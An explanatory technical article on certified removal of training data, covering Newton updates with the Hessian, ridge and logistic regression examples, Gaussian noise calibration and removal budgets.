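# Certified removal of training data by Hessian-based updates: how the update works and why it is costly

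## What certified removal promises

Certified removal, part of the field of machine unlearning, is a mathematical guarantee about deleting training data from a machine-learning model. When someone asks for certain examples to be deleted, the model's owner adjusts the parameters (the numbers that training sets) without retraining from scratch. The guarantee is that the adjusted model is nearly impossible to distinguish, by any statistical test, from one trained without those examples. One widely used method relies on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss.

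People may request removal under Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, which lets them demand erasure on grounds such as withdrawn consent or unlawful processing. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, lists erasure among the most frequently exercised data rights in its *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026). Other requests come from the model's owner, who may discover copyrighted or deliberately corrupted ("poisoned") data in the training set. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), 250 malicious documents were enough to compromise language models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

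Deleting a record from a database does not change a model that has already trained on it. According to the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), personal data may remain "absorbed" in the model's parameters, and outsiders may be able to extract it.

### Forget set, retained set and loss

A model with d parameters is trained on n examples, of which m are to be removed. These m examples are the forget set, and the rest are the retained set. Training looks for the parameters that minimise the regularised empirical risk, which is the sum of the model's losses (its errors) on the training examples plus a penalty on large parameters. Some papers use the average loss instead of the sum.

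The gradient of this loss at a given set of parameters is the list of its slopes, one for each parameter, and it is zero at the minimum. The Hessian is the d-by-d matrix of second derivatives, which describe how the gradient changes as the parameters change.

A model with one parameter illustrates the gradient and the Hessian. Suppose it predicts the same number w for everyone, the training examples are 2, 3, 4 and 11, the loss on an example y is ½(w − y)², and the penalty is ½w². The sum of the losses and the penalty is smallest at w = 4. Suppose the person who contributed the 11 then asks for removal. On the retained examples 2, 3 and 4, the gradient at w = 4 is 2 + 1 + 0 from the losses plus 4 from the penalty, which is 7. Because the gradient is positive, a smaller w would lower the sum. The Hessian is 4, so the gradient drops by 4 for each unit that w drops and reaches zero at w = 4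 − 7/4 = 2.25. Training on 2, 3 and 4 alone would give exactly the same value. Subtracting the gradient divided by the Hessian from w is called the Newton update.

Researchers judge removal against the retrained model, the model trained on the retained set alone. Retraining works, but a large network may take a long time to train, and removal requests can keep arriving. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2020) defined certified removal in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* and timed retraining and a Newton update on a classifier for photographs of house numbers. Retraining the whole network took more than an hour and a half, while a Newton update to its last layer took 0.27 seconds.

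Exact removal also has shortcuts. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Forgetting*, describe a scheme called SISA, in which the owner splits the data into shards, trains one sub-model on each and combines the sub-models. A deletion then means retraining only the affected sub-model. This still meets the exact standard, but the owner has to plan for it before training, and retraining on even one shard of a large dataset may take a lot of compute. Certified removal gives up exactness for speed and quantifies the loss of exactness.

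### The two inequalities

The definition treats both procedures as random, because the owner adds random noise somewhere along the way. Each procedure then produces a probability distribution over possible models instead of one fixed model. Let T be any set of possible models. A removal procedure gives (ε, δ)-certified removal if, for every T, every training set and every permitted forget set,

P(updated model is in T) ≤ e^ε · P(retrained model is in T) + δ

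P(retrained model is in T) ≤ e^ε · P(updated model is in T) + δ

Each set T corresponds to a test that inspects a model's parameters and flags the model if it appears to have trained on the deleted example. T contains the models that the test flags. The first inequality limits how much more often the test can flag the updated model than the retrained one, and the second limits how much more often it can flag the retrained model than the updated one. Both inequalities hold for every T, so these limits apply to every test, including tests not yet invented.

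With ε = 1, the factor e^ε is about 2.72, so a test that flags 1% of retrained models can flag at most about 2.72% of updated ones, plus δ. With ε = 0.1, the cap is about 1.11%, plus δ. The δ term allows for rare outcomes in which the ratio exceeds e^ε, and is usually tiny, such as 10⁻⁵. If ε and δ are both zero, the two distributions are identical, which is what retraining achieves. With ε = 1 and δ left aside, an investigator who starts out thinking it equally likely that a model came from updating or from retraining can end up at most about 73% sure which it was.

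Guo and colleagues state the definition for one removed example and then extend their method to batches. Later versions of the definition allow forget sets of up to m examples. In these versions, the retrained model also goes through the same final step, with an empty forget set, so that it carries noise too. Otherwise, the investigator could tell the two models apart by looking for the noise.

The guarantee covers only the updated model, so it does not protect against someone who kept a copy of the old model and can compare the two. Heinzler, Malihi and Sanyal (2026), in *Less Noise, Same Certificate*, point to attacks that use this comparison to recover information about the removed or retained data.

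### Why being close is not enough

Updated parameters can lie very near the retrained ones and still reveal the removed data. Guo and colleagues show this with a linear regression, a model that predicts a number as a weighted sum of input features. Their dataset has d examples and d features. Example 1 has only feature 1 switched on, with target 1; example 2 has only feature 2 switched on, with target 2; and so on. Each weight therefore depends on a single example. Weight 3 is nonzero if example 3 is in the data and exactly zero if it is absent, because training starts from zero or the penalty pulls the weight there. If an update to remove example 3 leaves weight 3 close to zero but not exactly zero, the weight reveals that the example was in the data.

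Suppose an approximate method removes example 3 and shrinks weight 3 to 0.001. The updated model is very close to the retrained model, and their predictions hardly differ. But anyone who reads the weights can tell that example 3 was in the training data, because retraining without it would make weight 3 exactly zero. Let T be the set of all models with a non-zero third weight. The updated model is in T with probability 1 and the retrained model with probability 0, so no ε satisfies the definition unless δ is 1.

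The owner can fix this by adding random noise with a typical size of 0.005 to weight 3 in both models. A reading of 0.001 is then about as likely from one model as from the other.

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) raises the opposite objection to closeness, that different datasets can lead to the same parameters. Each training step follows the average gradient of a small batch of examples, and the paper found that an owner can often swap in other examples that give almost the same average. An owner could thus leave the model untouched, present a plausible training log that omits the deleted data, and claim to have removed it. The paper concludes that removal is a property of the procedure and cannot be determined from the parameters.

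Certified removal only partly escapes this objection. Its inequalities concern the distribution of a procedure's outputs, not any particular model, but a person who receives only the final parameters still needs an audit to check that the owner ran the procedure and drew the noise honestly.

### Relation to differential privacy

The inequalities come from differential privacy, an older guarantee about learning algorithms. A differentially private algorithm produces nearly the same distribution of models whether or not any single record is in the training data, with ε and δ measuring the gap as before. Certified removal instead compares updating with retraining, on the same retained set.

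Differential privacy is therefore sufficient for certified removal. If no single record makes a noticeable difference to the model, the owner can meet a deletion request by leaving the model unchanged. Covering several deletions requires a smaller ε in training. To cover ten removals at a given ε, Guo and colleagues trained their differentially private network at ε/10.

Certified removal does not require differential privacy. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a new case by looking up the most similar stored example, is not differentially private because it stores its training data directly. Removing an example only requires deleting it from storage, which leaves a classifier identical to one that never had it, so ε = 0.

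Relying on differential privacy alone lowers accuracy. In the house-number experiment, at ε of about 0.1 and with support for ten removals, the fully private network classified 22.7% of test digits correctly. Guo and colleagues also tried a mixed design, in which a private network extracts features and a final linear layer supports removal by Newton updates. It reached 71.2% at about the same ε. The comparison shows how much accuracy an owner can regain by making one layer removable, though it doesn't include a network free of privacy noise, since most of the mixed design was still private.

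Huang and Canonne (2023), in *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy*, determined how many examples a model trained with differential privacy can lose before its accuracy suffers, a quantity known as deletion capacity. This capacity shrinks as the number of parameters d grows. *The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* (2024) contrasts it with the capacity of a method that actively updates the model, which does not shrink in this way.

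Heinzler and colleagues explain that differential privacy adds more noise than removal needs because it has to hide every record in the dataset, whereas removal has to hide only the deleted records. Noise for differential privacy must therefore suit the worst possible dataset. Their simplest example is the median of a list of numbers between 0 and 100. If the retained set has a median of 50, with neighbours at 49 and 51, adding one record moves the median by at most 0.5. In the worst possible dataset, one record can move it by 50, so the noise for removal here can be a hundred times smaller than the noise for differential privacy.

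### Estimate, then add noise

The usual recipe for certified removal has two parts. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks*, set it out as a theorem:

1. Compute an estimate of the retrained model, and prove that it lies within some distance Δ of the true one.
2. Add independent Gaussian (bell-curve) noise to every parameter, with standard deviation σ ≥ (Δ/ε) · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)).

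The result satisfies (ε, δ)-certified removal. The estimate is typically a Newton update, and some methods add the noise during training instead of afterwards. Kuang and Xia (2026) still use this approach in *Minimax Gaussian Mechanisms for Continual Machine Unlearning*, calibrating Gaussian noise to the error of Newton updates when deletion requests arrive one after another.

For ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, √(2 ln 125,000) is about 4.84, so the noise on each parameter must be about 4.8 times the error bound Δ. Reducing ε to 0.1 multiplies the noise by ten, to about 48Δ. Raising δ tenfold to 10⁻⁴, with ε still at 1, lowers the noise only to about 4.3Δ.

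This works because the added noise turns the updated and retrained models into two distributions of the same shape, with centres at most Δ apart. If each distribution is nearly five times as wide as that gap, it is hard to tell which one a single sampled model came from.

The guarantee requires Δ to be a proved upper bound, because the owner cannot measure the actual distance without retraining, which the method is meant to avoid. The guarantee still holds if the bound is loose, but the owner adds more noise than the true error requires. If the proof of the bound relies on false assumptions, the owner has no guarantee.

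The formula is proven only for ε up to 1. Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, showed that it cannot extend to large ε, because the noise needed shrinks no faster than 1/√ε while the formula shrinks as 1/ε. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Reviewing and Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, found that for δ = 10⁻⁵ the formula gives too little noise once ε exceeds about 8.43, and listed a dozen papers that had used it where it fails. For ε up to 1, the formula gives more noise than necessary. Balle and Wang give an exact condition that a computer can solve for σ; for ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, σ is about 3.7Δ instead of the formula's 4.8Δ. Zhang and colleagues mention this tighter version but keep the classical formula for simplicity.

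The number of parameters, d, does not appear in the formula, but the total noise grows with it. Each parameter receives its own noise, so the parameter vector moves a total distance of about σ√d. With a million parameters, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, that distance is roughly 4,800Δ. If the parameter vector has a Euclidean norm of 50, an error bound of Δ = 0.01 requires noise with about the same norm.

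## Ridge regression: one update reaches the retrained model

Ridge regression is the simplest case of removal by Newton update, because a single step gives exactly the retrained model. Ridge regression is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. It predicts wᵀx, where x is the vector of d input features and w is the vector of weights. The loss on one example with target y is half the squared error, ½(wᵀx − y)². Guo and colleagues sum the losses over the n training examples and add a penalty of (λn/2)‖w‖², where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and the constant λ sets the penalty's strength. The penalty is proportional to n, so each example in effect adds (λ/2)‖w‖² to it.

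### Deriving the update

Training on all n examples ends at the parameters w*, where the gradient of the loss summed over all of them is zero. After a deletion request, the owner needs the parameters where the gradient of the loss on the retained data is zero. If g is the gradient of this retained-data loss at w* and H is its Hessian, then moving the parameters by a small step s changes the gradient to approximately g + Hs. Setting this to zero gives the Newton update, s = −H⁻¹g.

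Computing g directly means adding up the gradients of all n − m retained examples. But the whole-data gradient is the retained part plus the forget set's part, and at w* the two add up to zero. So g = −Δ, where Δ is the sum of the forget set's loss gradients plus its share of the penalty gradient, mλw*. The update becomes

w⁻ = w* + H⁻¹Δ

The sum in Δ runs over the m deleted examples instead of the n − m remaining ones. To delete one record from a training set of 45,000, the owner computes one gradient instead of 44,999.

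### An example with three data points

The example model again predicts the same number w for everyone, now with training examples 1, 2 and 6 and λ = 0.25. The gradient of the whole sum is (w − 1) + (w − 2) + (w − 6) + 0.75w, or 3.75w − 9, so training ends at w* = 2.4. The person who contributed the 6 then asks for its removal.

1. The forget gradient is 2.4 − 6 = −3.6 from the loss, plus 0.25 × 2.4 = 0.6 from the penalty, which makes −3.0.
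2. The Hessian on the retained data is 1 for each of the two remaining examples, plus 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 from the penalty, which makes 2.5.
3. The update is w⁻ = 2.4 − 3.0/2.5 = 1.2.

Retraining on 1 and 2 alone gives the same answer, since the gradient is then 2.5w − 3, which is zero at 1.2.

The forget-gradient shortcut works only if training has reached the minimum. If training had stopped early at 2.5, the whole-data gradient there would be 0.375 instead of zero, and the shortcut would give 1.35. Summing the gradients of the retained examples would still give 1.2.

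The 0.6 comes from the deleted example's share of the penalty, which is removed along with it. Some owners instead keep the penalty fixed regardless of the number of examples, as in the earlier example with 2, 3, 4 and 11. In this case, a fixed penalty would stay at 0.375w² after the deletion. The forget gradient would then be −3.6, the Hessian would be 2.75, and both the update and retraining would give about 1.09. The right version depends on how the owner would have trained without the deleted data.

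Mixing the two conventions gives a wrong answer. For example, combining a forget gradient of −3.6 with a Hessian of 2.5 gives 0.96, which matches neither retrained model. The Newton formula in *Algorithms that Approximate Data Removal* (Suriyakumar and Wilson, 2022) has this mismatch, because it includes the penalty in the Hessian but not in the forget gradient. The ½ in the loss also affects the Hessian. With it, the Hessian of one example's loss is xxᵀ, the d-by-d table of products of its features. Guo and colleagues give xxᵀ for a squared loss without the ½, but the correct Hessian for that loss is 2xxᵀ.

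### Why the update needs the Hessian

The forget gradient measures how strongly the deleted examples pulled on each weight, and the Hessian converts that pull into a distance. Suppose a house-price model has one weight for gardens and one for swimming pools. Among the retained houses, 100 have a garden, one has a pool and none has both, and the penalty adds 1 to the curvature for each weight. The Hessian then has 101 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A forget gradient of 10 on each weight moves the garden weight by 10/101, or about 0.1, and the pool weight by 10/2, or 5. Changing the garden weight worsens the fit on 100 houses, so a small change is enough to balance the pull, while only one house and the penalty hold the pool weight in place.

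*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) describes the inverse Hessian as measuring the "resistance" of the other training points to a removal. *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation* (2026) likewise finds that the estimate changes most when the deleted point's gradient lines up with the flattest directions of the loss.

The update needs the full Hessian because features overlap. If the Hessian has 2 in both diagonal entries and 1 in the others, a forget gradient of 3 on the first weight alone moves that weight up by 2 and the second weight down by 1. The lower second weight compensates for the higher first weight in predictions for houses with both features. Dividing each gradient by its own diagonal entry would move only the first weight, by 1.5.

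Koh and Liang tested what happens without the Hessian, using a classifier that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. They estimated how much each training image helped the model recognise one particular 7. Many training images of 7s made the model worse at recognising it, but with the inverse Hessian left out of the formula, all of them appeared to help.

### Why the step is exact

For ridge regression, the Hessian on the retained data is XᵀX + λ(n − m)I, where X is the table of retained features, with one row per example, and I is the identity matrix. This Hessian does not depend on the weights, so the gradient after a step s of any size is exactly g + Hs, and the step that makes it zero reaches the minimum. With other losses, such as the one for logistic regression, the Hessian changes with the weights, and one step usually does not reach the minimum.

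Guo and colleagues measure an update's error by the gradient residual, the gradient of the loss on the retained data after the update. For squared loss this residual is exactly zero, so the update satisfies certified removal with ε = 0 and without added noise.

Deleting data exactly, without adding noise, can preserve accuracy. In *Forgetting by Rewriting*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) compared two classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, using the same fixed image features from a pretrained network. Ridge regression with exact deletion labelled 96.2% of test images correctly. Logistic regression reached 96.7% without noise and 94.8% with enough noise to certify 1,000 removals at ε = 1.

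The same team tested whether rounding errors build up by deleting 1,000 examples one after another from ridge models on six sets of image features. The final weights differed from retrained ones by less than one part in a billion, and the test predictions were identical in all 12 runs.

The update is exact only for the parts of the system that it recomputes. If the features come from a pretrained network, the update does not remove what that network learned from the deleted person's data. The choice of λ can also depend on the deleted examples, because owners usually try several values and keep the one that scores best on held-out data. In the experiments of Bhattacharjee and colleagues, the best value typically beat the next best by a single held-out image, so they recheck the choice after each deletion. With this recheck, their method matched full retraining in all 2,400 requests they tested,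 including requests to models that had also trained on their own predicted labels for unlabelled images. Suriyakumar and Wilson prove that the approximate removal methods in use by 2022 fail when the model was selected by this kind of tuning.

As with any certified removal, comparing the old and new models can still reveal the deleted data. In the three-point example, the weight falls by 1.2. Multiplying −1.2 by the Hessian, 2.5, recovers the forget gradient, −3.0. Subtracting the penalty share of 0.6 leaves −3.6. This equals 2.4 − y, so the deleted value was 6.

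Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested a less informed attacker, who sees only how well each model fits candidate images. They deliberately overfitted small ridge classifiers so that there was information to leak. With only the new model, the attack did no better than chance. With both the old and new models and a single deletion, it ranked the deleted image above another image 99.98% of the time.

### The rank-one shortcut

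Inverting a d-by-d matrix takes on the order of d³ operations. With a fixed penalty, an owner who has stored the inverse from training can avoid this. Let A be the Hessian on all the data. Deleting one example subtracts xxᵀ from A, and every row of xxᵀ is a multiple of the same list of features. Mathematicians call this a rank-one change, and the Sherman–Morrison formula of 1950 gives the new inverse directly from the old one:

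1. Multiply the stored inverse by the deleted example's features to get a vector u = A⁻¹x. This takes d² multiplications.
2. Compute the example's leverage, h = xᵀu, a number from 0 up to (but not including) 1. It measures how strongly the example pulls the model's prediction for itself.
3. Set the new weights to w⁻ = w* + u(xᵀw* − y)/(1 − h).
4. Add uuᵀ/(1 − h) to the stored inverse, so that it is ready for the next request. This again takes on the order of d² operations.

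In the three-point example with a fixed penalty, A = 3.75, so u and h are both about 0.267. The prediction error on the deleted point is 2.4 − 6 = −3.6. The new weight is 2.4 − 0.267 × 3.6/0.733, or about 1.09, which is the same weight that retraining gives.

For a model with 1,537 weights, d² is about 2.4 million and d³ about 3.6 billion. Bhattacharjee and colleagues timed two ways to delete an example from a model of this size trained on 45,000 examples. Subtracting the example from stored totals and solving for the weights again was 52 to 70 times faster than retraining, and updating the stored inverse was 158 to 193 times faster. Operation counts alone would suggest a much larger gain for the stored inverse, but much of its time probably goes to moving the matrix in and out of memory. To delete m examples at once, the related Woodbury formula replaces the division by 1 − h with the inversion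 of an m-by-m matrix, which takes little compute when m is small compared with d.

The stored totals are XᵀX and the sum of each example's features times its target. In the three-point example they are 3 and 9, and removing the 6 leaves 2 and 3. Adding the remaining penalty of 0.5 to the 2 gives a weight of 3/2.5 = 1.2. In *Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics* (2026), Tavory, Gade and colleagues recommend this kind of update when a linear model of modest size is accurate enough. According to *Exact Federated Continual Unlearning for Ridge Heads on Frozen Foundation Models* (2026), the update works as long as the retained matrix stays positive definite, meaning the loss still curves upward in every direction. A penalty above zero guarantees this.

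If the penalty shrinks with each deletion, the deletion also lowers every diagonal entry of the Hessian by λ. The change is then no longer rank-one, so the shortcut does not apply directly. In *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning*, Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026) first reduce the penalty to its new size while keeping all the data, then remove the example with the Sherman–Morrison formula. In the three-point example, reducing the penalty raises the weight from 2.4 to about 2.57, and removing the 6 lowers it to 1.2. The inverse Hessian for the reduced penalty does not depend on which example is deleted, so the owner can compute it before any request arrives. But the next deletion needs another inverse, so a fixed penalty is easier to maintain.

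### Newton step and influence function

Many papers use a similar formula called the influence function, or infinitesimal jackknife. It uses the same forget gradient but computes the Hessian on all the data, including the examples being removed. In the three-point example that Hessian is 3.75, so the influence function gives 2.4 − 3.0/3.75 = 1.6 instead of 1.2.

The difference comes from how statisticians derived the influence function. They asked how fast the parameters change when one example begins to count slightly less in training. At the start, the example still contributes its full curvature, so the Hessian includes it. Estimating the effect of deletion this way assumes that the initial rate stays constant until the example counts for nothing.

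In the three-point example, the weight initially falls by 0.8 per unit of importance removed from the 6. As the 6's importance falls to zero, the curvature decreases, so the rate rises to 1.8. The weight falls by 0.48 over the first half of the removal and 0.72 over the second, for a total of 1.2. The influence function uses the initial rate of 0.8 throughout.

For ridge regression with a fixed penalty and one deletion, the influence function is the Sherman–Morrison update without the division by 1 − h, where h is the deleted example's leverage. It therefore falls short by a fraction h of the true change. The leverages of all the examples add up to less than d, so the average is below d/n. With 1,537 weights and 45,000 examples, the average shortfall is under 3.5%. The shortfall can be much larger for an unusual example, and it also grows as d approaches n.

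Koh and Liang trace the idea to work by the statisticians R. Dennis Cook and Sanford Weisberg in the 1970s and 1980s, and to Louis Jaeckel's infinitesimal jackknife of 1972. Early users wanted to find data points with an outsized effect on a regression. Their datasets were typically small; one in Cook and Weisberg's 1980 paper had 24 examples, for a model with 10 parameters. Koh and Liang brought the method to modern machine learning to find which training examples were responsible for a prediction. They average the loss over the n training examples, so deleting an example means changing its weight by −1/n.

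For that purpose, the ranking of examples often matters more than the size of each effect. *Under the Influence* (2026), for instance, drops the factor 1/n from its influence score. Removal needs the right size, because an update that is too small leaves some of the deleted example's effect in the weights.

Daryl Pregibon used the Newton step in 1981 to estimate the effect of deleting one example from a logistic regression, and *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) credits him with noticing how accurate the estimate was. Guo and colleagues call their update an influence function and cite Cook and Weisberg, but it is a Newton step because they compute the Hessian on the retained data.

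Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, compared the Newton step with the influence function for logistic regression, where neither is exact. Assuming random, normally distributed features and an n much larger than m² and d², they proved that the Newton step's error for randomly chosen forget sets grows in proportion to md/n², up to logarithmic factors. When d is much larger than m, the influence function's error is larger by a factor of about √(d/m). With 512 parameters and 8 deletions, that factor is 8, leaving constants aside. The Newton step was also substantially more accurate in an experiment on film reviews with features from the language model BERT, especially for larger forget sets.

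The influence function takes less computation than a Newton step. It reuses one inverse Hessian, computed at training time, for every later request, and the effects of separate deletions add up. A Newton step needs a new inverse for each forget set. Suriyakumar and Wilson chose the infinitesimal jackknife for this reason. For m requests arriving one at a time, their method takes on the order of md² operations, compared with md³ for Newton steps that invert a new Hessian each time. Their method adds noise to cover its error, which is larger than a Newton step's.

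For ridge regression with a fixed penalty, the Sherman–Morrison formula reduces the Newton step to d² operations per deletion as well. The influence function then saves little time over the Newton step, and using it would require the owner to add noise that the exact update does not need.

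## Logistic regression: bounding and hiding the remaining error

Logistic regression predicts the probability that an example belongs to one of two classes. For this model, one Newton update lands close to the retrained model but not exactly on it. Guo and colleagues, who developed certified removal around this case, prove an upper limit on the remaining error and hide it with random noise in the training loss. They retrain once the errors from successive deletions add up to more than the noise can hide.

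### An example with one weight

Suppose a model has a single weight w and gives every example the same probability of being positive, p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)). The loss is −ln p on a positive example and −ln(1 − p) on a negative one. The training set has three positive examples and one negative, and the penalty added to the summed losses is (λn/2)w², with λ = 0.1 and n = 4. Each positive example contributes p − 1 to the gradient, the negative one contributes p, and the penalty contributes 0.4w, so the gradient is 4p − 3 + 0.4w. Training ends where the gradient is zero, at w* ≈ 0.7369, where p ≈ 0.676.

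Someone who contributed a positive example then asks for its removal.

1. The forget gradient is p − 1 ≈ −0.3237 from the loss, plus λw* ≈ 0.0737 from the penalty, which makes −0.25.
2. Each of the three retained examples adds p(1 − p) ≈ 0.2189 to the Hessian, and the remaining penalty adds 0.3, which makes 0.9567.
3. The update is w⁻ = 0.7369 − 0.25/0.9567 ≈ 0.4756.

Retraining on the three remaining examples gives w = 0.4827, while the update gives 0.4756, about 0.007 too far. The curvature p(1 − p) grows as w approaches zero, and the Hessian rises from 0.957 at the old weight to 1.008 at the retrained one, so the gradient falls faster than it would under the constant Hessian used in the Newton step. The gradient residual, which is the gradient of the retained-data loss at the updated weight, is about −0.0072.

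Even an error this small can reveal that a fourth example was deleted and which label it had. Suppose an investigator knows the three retained examples and the updated weight. Retraining on those three gives a weight of 0.4827, while the update gives 0.4756 if the deleted example was positive. If it was negative, training ended at w* = 0 and the update gives 0.4762.

### Bounding the gradient residual

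Guo and colleagues put a limit on the gradient residual, not on the distance to the retrained model. For one deletion, they prove that

‖∇L(w⁻)‖ ≤ γ(n − 1)‖H⁻¹Δ‖² ≤ 4γC² / (λ²(n − 1))

Here L is the loss on the retained data, Δ is the forget gradient, and the double bars stand for the length of a vector. The constants have these meanings:

- C is the greatest possible length of one example's loss gradient. For logistic regression it is 1, provided that every example's feature vector has length at most 1.
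- γ limits how fast the second derivative of the loss can change as the score wᵀx changes. The paper uses γ = ¼ for logistic regression.
- λ is the strength of the penalty, and n − 1 is the number of retained examples.

The residual equals the change in the Hessian along the step, multiplied by the step. Each retained example's curvature can change by at most γ times the length of the step. With n − 1 retained examples, this gives the middle expression.

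The right-hand expression replaces the actual step with the longest one possible. The penalty makes the loss strongly convex, meaning it curves upward by at least λ(n − 1) in every direction. The forget gradient has length at most 2C, because the example's loss and its share of the penalty each contribute at most C. The step is therefore no longer than 2C/(λ(n − 1)).

Doubling the training set roughly halves the limit, and halving λ quadruples it. In the one-weight example, the true residual is 0.0072, the middle expression gives 0.051 and the right-hand expression gives 33. The right-hand value is much larger because it allows for a forget gradient as large as 2 and a Hessian as small as 0.3, while the actual values are 0.25 and 0.957.

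The middle expression can also be made tighter than in the paper by using the smallest valid γ for logistic regression, which is 1/(6√3), or about 0.096. Averaging the change in the Hessian along the step, instead of using its greatest value, then halves the bound. Together, these changes reduce the expression to 0.0099 in the example.

### Hiding the residual with noise in the training loss

To hide the residual's size and direction, the method uses a technique called loss perturbation, or objective perturbation. Chaudhuri and Monteleoni proposed it in 2008 for differential privacy, and *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* (2009) develops it further. Training minimises the usual loss plus a random linear term:

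Σ ℓ(wᵀxᵢ, yᵢ) + (λn/2)‖w‖² + bᵀw

The vector b has one entry per weight. The owner draws each entry from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ before training and then keeps b fixed. The term bᵀw is linear in the weights, so it adds the constant b to the gradient and nothing to the Hessian, and the Newton update keeps the same form.

An investigator who has the final weights and the retained data can compute the gradient of the ordinary loss, without the noise term. At a retrained model, this gradient exactly cancels the noise b, so it equals −b. At an updated model with residual u, it equals u − b. The gradient contains all the information in the weights, because strong convexity means that each possible gradient corresponds to exactly one set of weights. Without noise, the gradient would be zero for a retrained model and u for an updated one. The noise turns these two values into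 bell curves of the same width, with centres ‖u‖ apart, and the investigator sees a single draw from one of them.

If ‖u‖ never exceeds r, the update satisfies (ε, δ)-certified removal when σ = cr/ε, where c = √(2 ln(1.5/δ)). For δ = 10⁻⁴, c is about 4.39. The proof relies on the classical Gaussian noise theorem, so it covers ε up to 1.

Guo and colleagues also give a noise distribution that makes δ zero. The owner draws the noise vector's direction at random and its length from a gamma distribution. With 784 weights and ε = 1, this vector is typically more than six times as long as the Gaussian one at δ = 10⁻⁴, so the experiments use Gaussian noise.

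Noise b in the loss shifts the trained weights by roughly H⁻¹b. With σ = 10 and a penalty that contributes a curvature of 12, the shift is about 0.01 in a direction where the data raise the curvature to 1,000, and about 0.8 where only the penalty contributes curvature. The shift is therefore largest where the weights matter least to the fit. Noise added to the finished weights, as in the two-part recipe described earlier, has the same size in every direction, so it has to be large enough to hide the error in the flattest one.

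### The removal budget

Training fixes σ before any request arrives, so the owner uses the formula in reverse. The largest total residual that the noise can hide is σε/c, and this is the removal budget. For each request, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Compute the forget gradient, the Hessian on the retained data and the Newton step.
2. Compute a limit on the new residual and add it to a running total, which starts at zero.
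3. If the total is still within the budget, apply the step. Otherwise, retrain on the retained data with fresh noise and start the total again from zero.

The limits add up because each update leaves the earlier residuals in place. After one deletion, the gradient at the current weights is u instead of zero. The same weights exactly minimise the loss with −uᵀw added. This term is linear, so it doesn't change the Hessian, and the next update proceeds as before and leaves its own residual u′. The combined residual is u + u′, and its length is at most the sum of the two lengths. Summing the gradients of all retained examples at each request, instead of using the forget gradient, would also correct earlier residuals, but it would need another pass over the data each time.

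The proof also requires a bound on the residual that does not depend on b. The running total depends on b, because b influenced the weights, so the proof uses the budget, which is independent of b. The budget is a valid bound because the algorithm never releases a model whose running total exceeds it.

The published pseudocode differs from the paper's derivation in two places. Its training loss has a penalty of λn‖w‖² without the ½, and its Hessian leaves out the penalty. In the one-weight example, a Hessian without the penalty would move the weight to about 0.356, far past the retrained 0.4827. An implementation should follow the formulas in the paper's text.

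With σ = 10, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁴, the budget is 10/4.39, or about 2.28. Guo and colleagues test their method by training a classifier to tell 3s from 8s on about 12,000 images of handwritten digits from MNIST. At λ = 10⁻³, the worst-case limit for a single deletion is 1/(10⁻⁶ × 12,000), or about 83. This is more than 36 times the budget, so the owner would have to retrain at the first request. Staying within the budget for even one deletion would require a λ of about 0.006 or a training set of roughly 440,000 images.

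### A limit computed from the data

The worst-case limit has to hold for every dataset, but an owner needs one only for the dataset and the deletion at hand. Writing s for the Newton step H⁻¹Δ and X for the table of retained features, Guo and colleagues derive

‖∇L(w⁻)‖ ≤ γ · ‖X‖ · ‖s‖ · ‖Xs‖

As before, the residual is the change in the Hessian multiplied by the step. The penalty's part of the Hessian is constant and cancels out, leaving Xᵀ(D′ − D)Xs, where D and D′ are diagonal matrices of each retained example's second derivative before and during the step. No entry can change by more than γ‖s‖, and multiplying by Xᵀ lengthens a vector by a factor of at most ‖X‖.

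The owner can compute every factor:

- ‖s‖ is the length of the update, which the owner has already calculated.
- Xs lists how far the update moves the model's score for each retained example. It takes one multiplication of the feature table by a vector.
- ‖X‖ is the most that X can stretch a vector of length 1. Power iteration finds it by repeatedly multiplying a vector by XᵀX and rescaling the result.

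This limit is much smaller than the worst case because it uses the actual step, and most steps change most scores only slightly. In the one-weight example, every feature equals 1, so the formula gives 0.051, the same as the middle expression of the earlier bound.

On the MNIST task, the worst-case bounds were several orders of magnitude larger than the data-dependent ones. The true residual was far below the data-dependent bound, and the paper concludes that a tighter analysis could extend the budget further.

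Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld (2021), in *Hard to Forget*, reran the method on the same digits with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁴. They counted the deletions before the first retraining and averaged the count over 100 runs at each setting.

| λ | Accuracy at σ = 1 | Deletions at σ = 1 | Accuracy at σ = 10 | Deletions at σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 96.2% | 3.6 | 91.9% | 0 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 96.8% | 5.8 | 93.2% | 9.3 |
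| 10⁻³ | 95.8% | 16 | 95.4% | 132 |
| 10⁻² | 92.6% | 188 | 92.6% | 1,640 |

At λ = 10⁻³ and σ = 10, a budget of 2.28 lasted for 132 deletions, so the average deletion used about 0.017. The worst-case limit of 83 is nearly 5,000 times larger. Raising σ from 1 to 10 at this λ allowed eight times as many deletions and reduced accuracy by less than half a percentage point. At λ = 10⁻⁵, the same increase allowed no deletions. With such a weak penalty, the noise probably pushes the weights far along the flat directions, where each Newton step is long.

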